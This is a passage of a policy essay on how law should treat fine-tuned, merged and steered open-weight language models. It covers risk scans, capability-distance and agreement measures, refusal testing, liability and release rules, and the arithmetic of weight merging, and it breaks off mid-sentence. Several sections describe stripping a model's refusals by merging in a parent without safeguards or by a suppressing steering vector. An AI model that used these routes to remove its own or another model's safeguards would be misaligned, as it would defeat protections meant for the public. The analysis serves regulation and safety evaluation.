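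The fullest legal proposal comes from Hacker, a law professor, and Holweg, a professor of operations management, in *The regulation of fine-tuning* (December 2025). They argue that a modification is substantial, and should make the modifier a provider, if it substantially increases at least one relevant risk. The risks they list include discrimination, false or harmful output, and biochemical or nuclear dangers.

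### A compute limit combined with a scan

Hacker and Holweg reject two simpler rules. The first would treat every fine-tune as substantial until the modifier had shown, through comprehensive tests, that the risks were materially unchanged. They think this fits the logic of the AI Act but would be too burdensome for small companies. The second is the Commission's one-third criterion, which is easy to apply but misses small changes with large effects. Their example is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly in unrelated ones.

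Hacker and Holweg's own "compute and consequence scanning" test keeps the one-third limit and adds a scan for risks. A modifier becomes a provider if the change used more than a third of the original compute, or if the scan finds that it creates major risks. The modifier can rebut either finding only with extensive evidence. Hacker and Holweg admit that few modifications will reach a third, and accept such a high limit only because the scan always accompanies it.

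The scan comes from failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a product could fail and rank them by severity, likelihood and how hard they are to detect. The modifier considers what could go wrong for anyone the change might affect. This is much cheaper than laboratory testing, but it depends on judgement, and "major" is not defined by a number.

Hacker and Holweg work through several cases:

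| Change | Usually brings no provider duties | Likely to make the modifier a provider |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Looking up documents in an ordinary company archive | Looking up documents from a nuclear oversight agency |
| System prompt (standing instructions to the model) | Ordinary instructions | Instructions to produce hate speech or deceive people |
| Small fine-tune | Well-curated industrial data | Data from a source known for serious bias or hate speech |

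Hacker and Holweg would treat a company as a model provider because of its retrieval system only where the consequences could be catastrophic. They leave other serious harms to the ordinary law on compensation. If a factory's retrieval system finds an outdated maintenance manual and a worker gets hurt, for example, they would not make the factory a model provider, because the fault lies in the choice of documents. Tests of the model would not reveal this fault, since the testers would probably compare the answers with the same outdated manual.

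They would also impose the heaviest obligations, those for models with systemic risk, on a modifier only if the changed behaviour relates to a systemic risk. A significant increase in some other risk would bring only the basic duties, such as documentation.

### Applying the test to a merge

Hacker and Holweg discuss neither merging nor activation steering, so applying their view to either is an inference. A merge never comes near the compute limit, so the outcome depends on the scan. For a fine-tune, the scan mainly covers the new data. Because a merge has no new data, the modifier would have to examine the parent models instead: what their makers trained them to do, and whether anyone has removed their safeguards.

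The scan can distinguish between two merges that use the same amount of compute. The hobbyist who averages a French model with a fiction model would probably find no major new risk, but should find one immediately after merging in a version without refusals. Hacker and Holweg would presume that changing or bypassing the weights responsible for refusals is significant even if it takes little compute, and merging in a parent without refusals seems to do the same thing.

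Assessing a modification's effects on paper works less well when those effects are unexpected. If two models refuse harmful requests but the model made by averaging their weights does not, nobody will learn this from descriptions of the original two. The problem also applies to fine-tuning. Hacker and Holweg reject simple limits on data or compute because small changes can have unexpected effects, but those are the effects an assessment on paper is most likely to miss.

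They recommend comparative testing, which partly fills this gap. The modifier runs the same tests on the original model and the modified one, then compares the results. For a merge, the modifier would compare the new model with each parent.

Steering is harder to classify because Hacker and Holweg say that a substantial modification generally involves a change to the weights, and a steering vector doesn't change them. But they make exceptions for dangerous system prompts, which don't change the weights either. If a modification should be judged by its effects, a vector that suppresses refusals should count as much as a weight edit that removes them.

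Hacker and Holweg would treat a modification as insubstantial if it reduces several kinds of risk and increases only one, provided the reduced kinds matter most for the system's intended purpose. This part of their proposal needs repair because general-purpose models have no "intended purpose", as Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*. If a merge made fewer factual errors and showed less bias but refused almost nothing, whether it counted as insubstantial could depend on the purpose its maker wrote down.

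At present, a modifier either becomes a provider or has no duties for the model. Hacker and Holweg propose intermediate duties. Anyone who makes a substantial modification would have to evaluate its risks before release, in proportion to the change. For a minor modification, they would have to keep a record of the scan and document what they did, which might take a page of notes for the French storytelling model.

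### Measuring how far a model has moved

A regulator may want a number rather than the judgement a scan gives. Pacchiardi and colleagues looked for such a number in a study they wrote as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. They asked when a modified model has changed so much that the law should treat it as a new one, and they offer two direct measures.

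The first compares capability profiles. In the companion study *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) choose four broad abilities: attention and search; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. A language model uses written rubrics to rate how much of each ability each test question requires. To score a model on reasoning, testers group the questions by how much reasoning they require, leaving out any that require more of another ability. The model's score is the level at which it answers half the questions correctly.

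The distance between two profiles is the sum of the differences, ignoring whether each is a gain or a loss:

d = |o₁ − m₁| + |o₂ − m₂| + |o₃ − m₃| + |o₄ − m₄|

Here o₁ to o₄ are the original model's four scores and m₁ to m₄ the modified model's. The formula gives the L1 distance between the two sets of scores. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer it to the largest single difference because successive changes add up. If one person raises a model's reasoning score by 0.3 and the next raises its comprehension score by 0.3, the L1 distance from the original is 0.6, while the largest single difference is still 0.3. The L1 distance is therefore useful for open-weight models, which many people may modify in turn, but only if everyone measures from the same original. If the limit were 0.5 and each person compared their version only with the one they had downloaded, each would measure a change of 0.3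 and neither would exceed the limit.

The formula counts gains and losses equally, so a compressed model that loses half a point on every ability and a model that gains half a point on every ability are both at a distance of 2 from the original. That makes sense for deciding whether a model is new, but a regulator concerned about danger would care much more about the gains.

The second measure compares individual answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed it under the name CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. Two models can each answer half the questions correctly and yet succeed on different halves, which a profile may not show. CAPA uses multiple-choice questions and the probability each model gives to each option:

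CAPA = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A is the observed agreement, meaning the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities. To calculate it, multiply the two models' probabilities for each option, add the products and average over all questions. E is the agreement to expect from two unrelated models that are equally good at finding the right answer:

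E = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) × the average of 1/(n − 1)

p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and n is the number of options in a question. The first part covers cases where both models are right, and the second covers those where both are wrong and happen to choose the same wrong option. The formula subtracts E because good models often agree just by being right. For example, two unrelated models that are each 90 percent accurate will agree on at least 81 percent of questions.

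Suppose every question has four options and each model gives the correct option an average probability of 0.8. Then E is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. If A is 0.90, CAPA is about 0.71. A score of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means the same agreement as between unrelated models, and a negative score means less.

CAPA needs a baseline, because a model that is unsure of its answers scores below 1 even against an exact copy of itself. For example, a model that always gives the correct option a probability of 0.8 and divides the rest equally among the other options scores exactly 0 against its own copy. A regulator would therefore have to compare the modified model's score against the original with the original's score against itself. Counting only each model's preferred answer avoids the problem, but Goel and colleagues found that version less informative.

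Pacchiardi and colleagues favour the profiles because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by the breadth of what they can do, and a comparison of answers covers only the questions someone chose. Profiles also predict performance on unfamiliar tasks better than such comparisons do.

### A model that keeps its scores and loses its refusals

The following figures are invented. They describe a model before and after someone removes its refusals.

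| | Original | Modified | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and search | 4.1 | 4.1 | 0 |
| Comprehension and expression | 4.6 | 4.5 | 0.1 |
| Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 3.9 | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| Harmful requests refused | 95% | 5% | Not in the profile |

The profile distance between the original and modified models is 0.2. A limit low enough to catch this change would also catch many trivial ones, so under any practical limit the two count as the same model. Yet the modification raises the share of harmful requests the model answers from 1 in 20 to 19 in 20.

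CAPA's result depends almost entirely on which questions the testers ask. It would miss the change too if the questions were about history or physics. It would detect the change if the questions were harmful requests and an evaluator sorted each reply into "refused" or "answered", with refusal as the correct option. E would then be 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.095. The models could agree on at most 10 percent of the requests, so CAPA could not exceed 0.006, about the level of two unrelated models.

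Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a system's propensities, meaning what it tends to do, may change, and its risk with them, while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding a propensity profile but leave that to future work. A regulator could use their study to measure how much a system has changed, but they don't set a threshold for either measure, because they regard it as a policy choice and had no data on how many models each possible threshold would cover.

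Three of the four researchers who wrote the study have since worked on propensities with others. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) note that more of an ability helps with a task, while a tendency can be too weak or too strong. In their model, success is likely when the tendency lies within a certain range. Refusal fits this pattern well, since a model that refuses everything is useless. The researchers used prompts to push models towards or away from four tendencies, including risk aversion and answering beyond one's knowledge. Tendencies measured on one set of questions predicted behaviour on others, and tendencies and capabilities together predicted it better than either alone.

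*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the list to 28 propensities, with more than 8,300 test questions. The list includes conformity, altruism and Machiavellianism, but not refusal of harmful requests. The questions are also still rough. Each has an intended range of tendencies for which a given answer is right. An automated rater identified that range exactly for only 30.5 percent of the questions, though it came within one level at both ends for 83.2 percent.

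A regulator can measure refusals without waiting for this research, because sets of harmful requests for testing them already exist. The refusal rate should probably have its own limit and stay out of the capability sum, because combining them would require someone to decide how many points on a reasoning test should count the same as a 90-point fall in refusals.

### Whether the tests are reliable enough

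If legal duties depend on tests, the tests have to give consistent results. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that safety tests often don't. The team fine-tuned four small models on five harmless data sets, then gave them 1,840 unsafe requests from four collections. An 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, fine-tuned on school mathematics, looked much safer than the original on one collection and less safe on another. Two automated judges also disagreed. For the smallest model, one often found fewer harmful replies as training went on, while the other found that the model complied with more requests.

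Some results were wrong. After fine-tuning on multiple-choice science questions, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters often answered unsafe requests with a single letter, and the judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. It rated 49 percent of the most accurate version's replies as harmful, against 27 percent of the original model's. A regulator relying on the 49 percent figure could have judged the model dangerous when it was actually broken.

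Goel and colleagues found that automated judges also err by favouring models whose mistakes resemble their own. In one case, a large Qwen model judged 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and only 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate. A judge closely related to one of a merged model's parents might make the same kind of error.

These findings matter most for small changes. Across all four collections, the most accurate version of the mathematics model gave harmful replies to 6.9 percent of requests, compared with 5.1 percent for the original. That difference is small enough that different tests disagree about its direction. A fall in refusals from 95 to 5 percent would show up in any competent test. Regulators could reduce the other errors by using several collections and an unrelated judge, and by checking that the replies make sense,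 as Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend. They would still need to set the threshold for triggering duties well above random variation, so moderate losses of safety would go unregulated.

### What testing would cost small firms

Pacchiardi and colleagues expect that testing whether a model's behaviour has changed significantly could be "moderately burdensome". Hacker and Holweg concede that their full approach could be prohibitive for small firms. They would let small firms that mainly customise existing models rely on the scan, codes of conduct and documentation templates.

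The burden depends heavily on the test. If a model with 70 billion parameters writes 500 tokens in reply to each of 1,840 requests, the calculation takes about 1.3 × 10^17 FLOP, or seven minutes on one A100 processor at its full rated speed. Real runs are far slower, but even one that took a hundred times as long would finish within twelve hours. Almost anyone who can run the model can therefore run a basic refusal test. Testing whether a merged model has become better at designing pathogens, however, requires specialists. A sensible rule might require the basic test of everybody and the more demanding ones only where the scan or the basic test gives a reason for them.

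Pacchiardi and colleagues hope to reduce the testing needed by finding proxies, such as the amount of data used or the strength of the alteration. Researchers would apply one method at many strengths to several models and measure how much their capability profiles changed. If the strength predicted the change well enough, modifiers could report the strength and skip the tests. For a merge, the proxy might be the mixing ratio. But a proxy that predicts only capability profiles will miss what the profiles miss, including when a model stops refusing harmful requests. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) similarly warns that thresholds based on data or cost, though relatively easy to measure, are open to gaming and liable to miss small fine-tunes that remove safeguards.

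Even if each test were small, testing every model would take a lot of work, because public repositories hold millions of them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that many are fine-tunes, merges and compressed versions of a few originals, and that nothing ensures anyone evaluates them before use. A regulator could not test them all, so the people who make them would have to do most of the testing. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) offers a template for a "safety card" whose results apply only to one release, so anyone who merges the model has to evaluate its safety again.

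### Not knowing the answer in advance

Developers can work out their duties before they start if the law uses a compute threshold, but not if duties depend on a modification's effects. Two developers can use the same technique and end up with different duties, and neither may know until the tests are done. This makes it harder for a company to decide whether a project is worthwhile.

Regulators could remove much of the uncertainty by publishing presumptions for common cases, much as Hacker and Holweg do. They could presume that merging in a model without safeguards is a substantial modification, and that merging models with intact safeguards is a minor one unless a short test shows that refusals have fallen markedly. EU practice already gives some weight to such comparisons. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies that have signed the EU's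 voluntary code can be excused from publishing certain safety summaries if their model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer".

Presumptions do less to correct the modifier's incentives. A modifier who carries out the scan takes on duties if it finds a major risk, and so has a reason not to look very hard. A fixed public test leaves less room for this, although a modifier can adjust a model until it passes. Hacker and Holweg rely partly on liability to keep modifiers honest, since someone who skips the scan may still have to pay for harm the modified model causes.

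## The view that duties should attach to companies, releases and uses

A law based on either compute or comparisons of test results requires somebody to decide when a changed model is different enough to matter. Supporters of the fourth view want to avoid that decision by attaching duties to something easier to identify than a model, such as a large company, the publication of weights, or the harm somebody eventually causes. They disagree about which to choose, and many would combine them.

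The differences show in a case where two companies lawfully publish open-weight models, and an individual using a false name downloads both, averages their weights and uploads the result to a public website. The merged model gives dangerous help that neither original model gave, and a stranger uses it to hurt people. Who should be held responsible for the harm?

### Regulating the large developers

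Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating frontier AI companies and using their spending to determine which ones the law covers. Their sample clause applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion, an illustrative amount, on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They do not settle what the duties should be, which could range from regular disclosure to the kind of licensing and constant inspection that nuclear power plants face.

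Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. Regulators can approve drugs one by one because a drug doesn't normally become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they supervise banks as institutions because a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is closer to banking because the products change quickly and much of the risk lies in how the company behaves. For instance, a company might hire a saboteur or let a foreign government steal a powerful algorithm, and a rule about the properties of models would address neither risk.

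This approach works well for modifications made inside a company. A law about models has to define a "new model", and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that lawmakers can do so well when developers keep fine-tuning and combining existing models. A covered company would instead report at regular intervals any major new capability or dangerous tendency in the systems it was training, storing or using. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk. If it merged two of its own models and got a much stronger one, it would have to report that, however little compute the merge took. The duty would also apply to a company that spent heavily but kept every model below 10^26 operations, a case California's law does not cover.

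California's law partly follows this approach. In July 2025, before the governor signed it, Ball and Ramakrishnan described a hybrid in which training one model above 10^26 operations brings the whole company under the law. They thought this hybrid could be a sensible intermediate step.

None of this would apply to the anonymous individual, who spends almost nothing. The companies that made the parent models would be responsible only for their own conduct, and only if they were large enough. On Heim and Koessler's optimistic estimate, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, so $1 billion would pay for about 140 of them. A company could publish several models that EU law presumes to pose systemic risk and stay far below the limit. If both parent models came from such companies, nobody in the case would have any duty under this rule.

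Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that company rules might not be adequate if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, though they think the rules would still be necessary. On how to regulate everyone else, they write that "we do not have any very good answer". A second set of company rules could work while only a manageable number of firms made such models. Strict limits on possessing models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They are more confident about investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly using frontier models. That would reduce the harm a merged model could do, but it would not make anyone answerable for that harm.

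The comparison with banks also fails once a company publishes a model's weights, because better management can no longer make the published copies safer. An open-weight model is more like the drug, except that anyone who has a copy can change it.

### Treating publication as the decisive act

Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them, and that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. Opponents of a ban accept much of this. In an industry letter defending open weights, Microsoft (2026) concedes that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". If nobody can undo a release, there is a good case for making the main duty apply just before it.

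In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic had agreed to further safeguards, as *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) recounts. Anthropic could obey the order at once because it controlled access to the models, which no company could do for a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

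*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release, in which a developer may publish a model more openly if a rigorous risk assessment supports it. Governments have been considering blunter measures. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that in July 2026 both the American and Chinese governments signalled plans to restrict open-weight models. By October, the Trump administration had what Conner (2026) calls a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. It had not published the framework, and outsiders could not tell which models were covered.

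In the anonymous case, the two companies followed the rules when they published, so a release rule gives no reason to punish them. The rule can apply to the individual, who also published weights but runs no company and used almost no compute, provided that lawmakers write it to cover altered weights as well as new ones. A regulator would probably turn first to the website that hosts the file, and could order hosting platforms and cloud providers to stop offering the altered version. This partly answers the common argument, described in a Tech Policy Press article, that safety controls for open models are pointless because users can remove them, sometimes within minutes.

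Even a broad rule about weights would not stop the individual from publishing a recipe with the two models' names, the mixing ratio and a few lines of code. Anyone could then download the two lawful models and merge them at home. To prevent this, the government would have to ban short written instructions, which looks much more like censorship than regulating weights does. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech under the US Constitution, but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections regardless. A written recipe seems to have a stronger claim to protection than weights do.

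The broader objection is that release rules burden open publication, most of which is harmless. Microsoft argues that organisations need open weights to control their own data, adapt models to their needs and avoid dependence on one supplier. It adds that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. An article in Just Security predicts that export controls on open models would be porous and could disrupt innovation. American rules might also miss the models that matter most, since most capable open-weight models are Chinese (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask whether anyone could implement a ban.

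One reply is that a release rule need not be a ban. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and says the company has never advocated banning open weights. The article in Just Security likewise recommends choosing how to release each model according to its risk. This would spare most publishers, but two models that pass separate tests could still be dangerous when combined. The number of hard decisions may also grow. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.

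### Liability and rules for use

The law could also leave models and their publication unregulated and hold people responsible for how they use a model. Someone who used a merged model to hurt people would be the first to be held responsible, under ordinary criminal law. It is harder to say whether the person who made the merge should also be liable.

The EU revised its Product Liability Directive in late 2024 to cover software and AI explicitly, and member states have until December 2026 to put the changes into national law. Under the Directive, manufacturers must compensate people for certain harms caused by defective products, even if nobody proves that the manufacturer was careless. Hacker and Holweg argue as follows that a modifier can become a manufacturer:

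1. Article 8(2) treats a person as a manufacturer if they substantially modify a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then make it available on the market.
2. Where product safety law defines a substantial modification, the Directive adopts that definition.
3. The AI Act is the specific product safety law for AI, so its definition applies.
4. Anyone whose modification makes them a provider under the AI Act therefore becomes a manufacturer too, if they put the result on the market.

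The weak point is the word "substantial". The Act defines it for high-risk AI systems, and Hacker and Holweg extend it to general-purpose models by analogy. No merge would qualify if courts borrowed the Commission's one-third compute criterion, but a dangerous merge would qualify under Hacker and Holweg's own test, which adds a scan for new risks. They also consider the EU's general rules on consumer product safety, where the test is whether an unforeseen change created a new hazard or increased the risk. A dangerous merge could meet that test as well, because the test doesn't depend on compute.

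A new manufacturer is liable only for defects in the part of the product that the modification affected. The Directive covers death and injury, damage to consumers' property, and the loss or corruption of their data. Discrimination and defamation fall under national law on compensation for harm, which usually requires victims to prove fault. Hacker and Holweg expect this to be difficult, and sometimes impossible, when several companies have worked on a model. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make proving fault easier, but withdrew it.

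Hacker and Holweg would divide responsibility by comparing the original model with the modified one. Suppose testers ask both the same 1,000 questions, and the modified model gives harmful advice 80 times. The modifier is responsible if the original gives such advice only twice, but the original provider is responsible if it does so 78 times. Where both contribute, for instance because the modifier made an existing problem much worse, the victim may be able to claim the full amount from either.

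For the anonymous merge, the court would need to test both parent models and the merged model. Since neither parent gave the dangerous help, the companies would normally owe nothing and the individual alone would be responsible. However, the Directive applies only to products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, so someone who merges models as a hobby and gives the result away is probably not a manufacturer. The victim would then have to identify the individual and prove fault under national law.

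The website might be easier to sue. In 2013, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for defamatory search suggestions if it failed to act once it knew about them. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to apply a similar standard to people who make generative models publicly accessible. They also propose giving model-hosting services duties like those the Digital Services Act imposes on online platforms. A site that ignored a warning about the merge could then be liable for later harm, though probably not for harm that occurred before the warning.

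Critics object that liability applies only after somebody is hurt, but its defenders reply that the prospect of paying damages changes behaviour beforehand. Following good practice helps a company show that it took reasonable care, which gives it a reason to test and record its changes. Hacker and Holweg would give original developers a similar incentive through a voluntary archive of unmodified models. If a developer had not deposited its model, courts would presume that the fault lay in the original model until the developer showed otherwise.

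That reply works for a company with a known address and assets to lose. It is much weaker for an anonymous individual, and hardly anyone who merges models could pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

Rules about use can apply before any harm occurs, but they can burden many people. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and users other than small businesses to produce risk plans and impact assessments when an AI system's decisions could materially affect someone's access to work or essential services. On their reading, an employer might have had to write an assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the post. Users also have little ability to detect a dangerous tendency in a model's weights.

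A narrower law can target a model's purpose. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* notes that a UK bill in 2025 proposed an offence covering AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. Such an offence can apply whether the person trained or merged the model. It suits models with an obvious criminal purpose, but does little about a general-purpose merged model that turns out to be dangerous.

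### When modifiers need duties of their own

In the same paper, Sophie Williams, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI take an intermediate position. They would first require the original developers, who generally have the resources to reduce risks, to deal with the risks of later modification. These developers might have to add safeguards or restrict some kinds of change. Modifiers would at first receive only voluntary guidance, because they are numerous and varied and may know too little about the underlying model to judge its risks.

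Governments would meanwhile monitor what modifiers do. Williams and colleagues would place duties on modifiers who could still raise risk to an unacceptable level despite the original developer's precautions. Those modifiers might have to test for new dangerous capabilities and report incidents.

Open-weight models seem likely to meet that condition sooner than closed ones. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can inspect the data and refuse a customer. The publisher of an open-weight model may stop publishing if lawmakers hold it responsible for whatever other people do with the model. Williams and colleagues warn that duties on original developers could make those developers too restrictive.

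In the anonymous case, the two companies would be held responsible first if they had neglected their precautions. But each might show that it had tested the changes it could foresee, and neither could have tested a combination with a model it had never seen. Williams and colleagues accept that original developers can't predict every modification, and that rules aimed only at those developers may leave a regulator unable to intervene directly when the developers' precautions fail. The individual would have had a duty to test the merge only if lawmakers had already decided that such merges could raise risk unacceptably. To decide that, lawmakers would need evidence of how much merging can add to a model's abilities and how far it can weaken safety training.

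## Whether combining and extrapolating weights adds capability

A merged model is rarely much better than its best parent on average over many tests, but it can be far better than any of them on a task that needs one skill from each. This is a problem for the argument that it is enough to cover the parent models, because a merged model may combine its parents' skills to do something that none of them could.

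### The arithmetic of merging and extrapolation

The formula for a weighted average of two models is:

θ_new = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

θ₁ and θ₂ are the two models' full lists of weights, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the first model counts.

Task arithmetic, which Ilharco and colleagues introduced in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), scales each task vector, τ = θ_tuned − θ_base, and adds the results to the base:

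θ_new = θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

In experiments on vision and language models, adding several vectors produced one model that did well on all the tasks. Subtracting a vector removed a behaviour, such as writing toxic text, and left the rest of the model's performance intact.

If a model had only two weights, (1.0, 2.0), fine-tuning it on French might give (1.4, 2.0), and fine-tuning it on fiction might give (1.0, 2.6). The task vectors would then be (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.6). Adding both to the base would give (1.4, 2.6), which keeps each change at full strength. Averaging the two fine-tuned models would give (1.2, 2.3), which halves each change.

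Task vectors can also partly or fully cancel each other. Suppose a third fine-tune, on legal writing, lowers the first weight to 0.6. Its task vector is (−0.4, 0), so adding it to the French one gives (0, 0), and the merged model is identical to the base model. In a real model with billions of weights, only some of the changes conflict, so a merge usually loses part of each skill.

*Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024) describes two popular methods meant to reduce this interference, TIES and DARE. TIES drops the smallest changes, then, for each weight, finds the overall direction of the remaining changes and averages only those in that direction. If the legal fine-tune had moved the first weight by −0.3, adding that to the French change of 0.4 would leave a change of 0.1. TIES would keep the French change and discard the legal one. DARE sets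 a random share of each vector's changes to zero and scales up the rest to compensate. If it drops 90 percent, it multiplies the rest by ten, and two vectors then overlap at only about 1 percent of the weights.

Weight extrapolation needs two versions of one model, from before and after a stage of training. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, use this formula:

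θ₂ = θ₁ + α(θ₁ − θ₀)

θ₀ is the model before the stage, θ₁ the model after it, and α the extra distance to go in the same direction. Extrapolating the French fine-tune by half, with α = 0.5, moves the first weight to 1.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.6, which gives (1.6, 2.0). This is the same as adding the French task vector to the base at one and a half times its strength.

### Why the parents usually need a common ancestor

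All this arithmetic assumes that a weight in a given position does the same job in both models. That is reasonable for two fine-tunes of one base, but not for models trained separately. Training starts from random weights, and the units in a layer could be in any order without affecting the output. The unit that responds to French text might be number 12 in one model and number 3,007 in the other, so averaging would blend each with something unrelated.

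Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) note in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* that software has to align the units of models without a shared training history before it can merge them. Versions of one model that share a training history are easier to merge, because the points between them in weight space tend to work about as well as the versions themselves. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) adds part of the explanation: when researchers add two task vectors to a base model, the merged model's internal features are roughly the sum of the two fine-tuned models' features. Nothing guarantees this in a non-linear network, but it seems to hold well enough for addition to work.

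The anonymous individual who averages two companies' models would therefore probably get nonsense if the companies had trained them independently. The case is realistic if both companies fine-tuned the same open-weight base. A cruder method, "frankenmerging", stacks whole layers from different models and doesn't require a shared base, but it is unreliable. When Akiba and colleagues tried it with standard settings, the resulting model solved no problems on their mathematics test.

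### Combining, recovering and exceeding

A merge can combine skills, so that one model has French from one parent and fiction writing from the other, though each skill is usually somewhat weaker than it was in the parent. Fine-tuning on one subject often damages skills in others, and merging the model with its base or with another fine-tune can recover some of what was lost. A merged model can also outperform all its parents at something they could all already do. Recovery is the least troubling of these outcomes for a regulator who has examined the base, because the base already had the ability and the examination could have found it.

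When a test needs two skills at once, a merged model that only combines its parents' skills can look as if it exceeds them. Suppose the test consists of mathematics problems written in Japanese. One parent understands the Japanese 90 percent of the time and gets the mathematics right 10 percent of the time, and the other parent is the reverse. If the skills are independent, each parent solves 9 percent of the problems (0.9 × 0.1), while a merged model that manages each part 70 percent of the time solves 49 percent (0.7 × 0.7). The merged model solves more than five times as many problems as either parent, even though it is worse than one at Japanese and worse than the other at mathematics.

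Akiba and colleagues, at the Tokyo company Sakana AI, found something close to this in 2024 when they merged a Japanese model with two English mathematics models, all three fine-tuned from Mistral-7B. They chose the merge settings with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the settings that have done best so far, in 1,000 trials on 1,069 school mathematics problems translated into Japanese. They then tested the best merged model on 250 other problems, counting an answer as correct only if the number was right and the working was in Japanese.

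| Model | Parameters | Japanese mathematics (% correct) | General Japanese (average score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese parent | 7 billion | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| Mathematics parent, WizardMath | 7 billion | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Mathematics parent, Abel | 7 billion | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| Best merge of the three | 7 billion | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| That merge with layers from the Japanese parent | 10 billion | 55.2 | 66.2 |
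| Best parent after fine-tuning on the same 1,069 problems | 7 billion | 43.2 | 55.9 |

The jump from 30 to 52 percent is about five times the standard error for 250 problems, so luck can't explain it. The scoring rule probably explains much of it, because the mathematics models would lose marks for correct working in English. But the merge also beat every fine-tuned model tested on the same problems, and it scored higher than all three parents, including the Japanese one, on general Japanese.

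The search made a large difference. With standard settings, a merge of the same three models scored 4.4 percent using TIES and 35.2 percent using DARE and TIES together. A regulator who knew only which models went into the merge could not have predicted how well the result would perform.

The search also took little compute. Assuming 300 tokens per answer, 1,000 trials on 1,069 problems take about 4.5 × 10^18 FLOP for a model of this size. One earlier stage of the Japanese parent's training, on 100 billion tokens, took about 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP, nearly a thousand times as much.

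### What larger studies have found since

Enthusiasm for merging grew out of public leaderboards. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, notes that merged models have topped several of them. But the top entries are the best of thousands of attempts, and many people who submitted merges had tuned them for the leaderboards' tests.

Hitit and colleagues tested ordinary merges instead. They took four open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and collected 12 publicly available fine-tunes of each, made for various purposes. They merged random selections of 2 to 12 fine-tunes and ran 16 benchmarks on the results. Only plain task arithmetic reliably beat the base model and every individual fine-tune, generally by less than 1 percent. TIES, which is meant to improve on task arithmetic, scored close to the base model.

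This is consistent with the Japanese result, because Hitit and colleagues measured how a typical merge affects average performance, whereas Akiba and colleagues looked for the best merge for one task. The Hitit figure is a good guide to how many of the merges on a public website deserve attention, but the Akiba figure is a better guide to what a determined person could make.

In 2025, the AI company Cohere also reported modest results from merging its own models. Hitit and colleagues cite that work as evidence that merges can keep much of each specialist model's performance in its own field but do not surpass it.

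The largest experiment is Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*. They trained nine specialists in branches of mathematics, science and programming from each of seven base models, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, and tested 10,866 merges. The average loss followed a simple formula:

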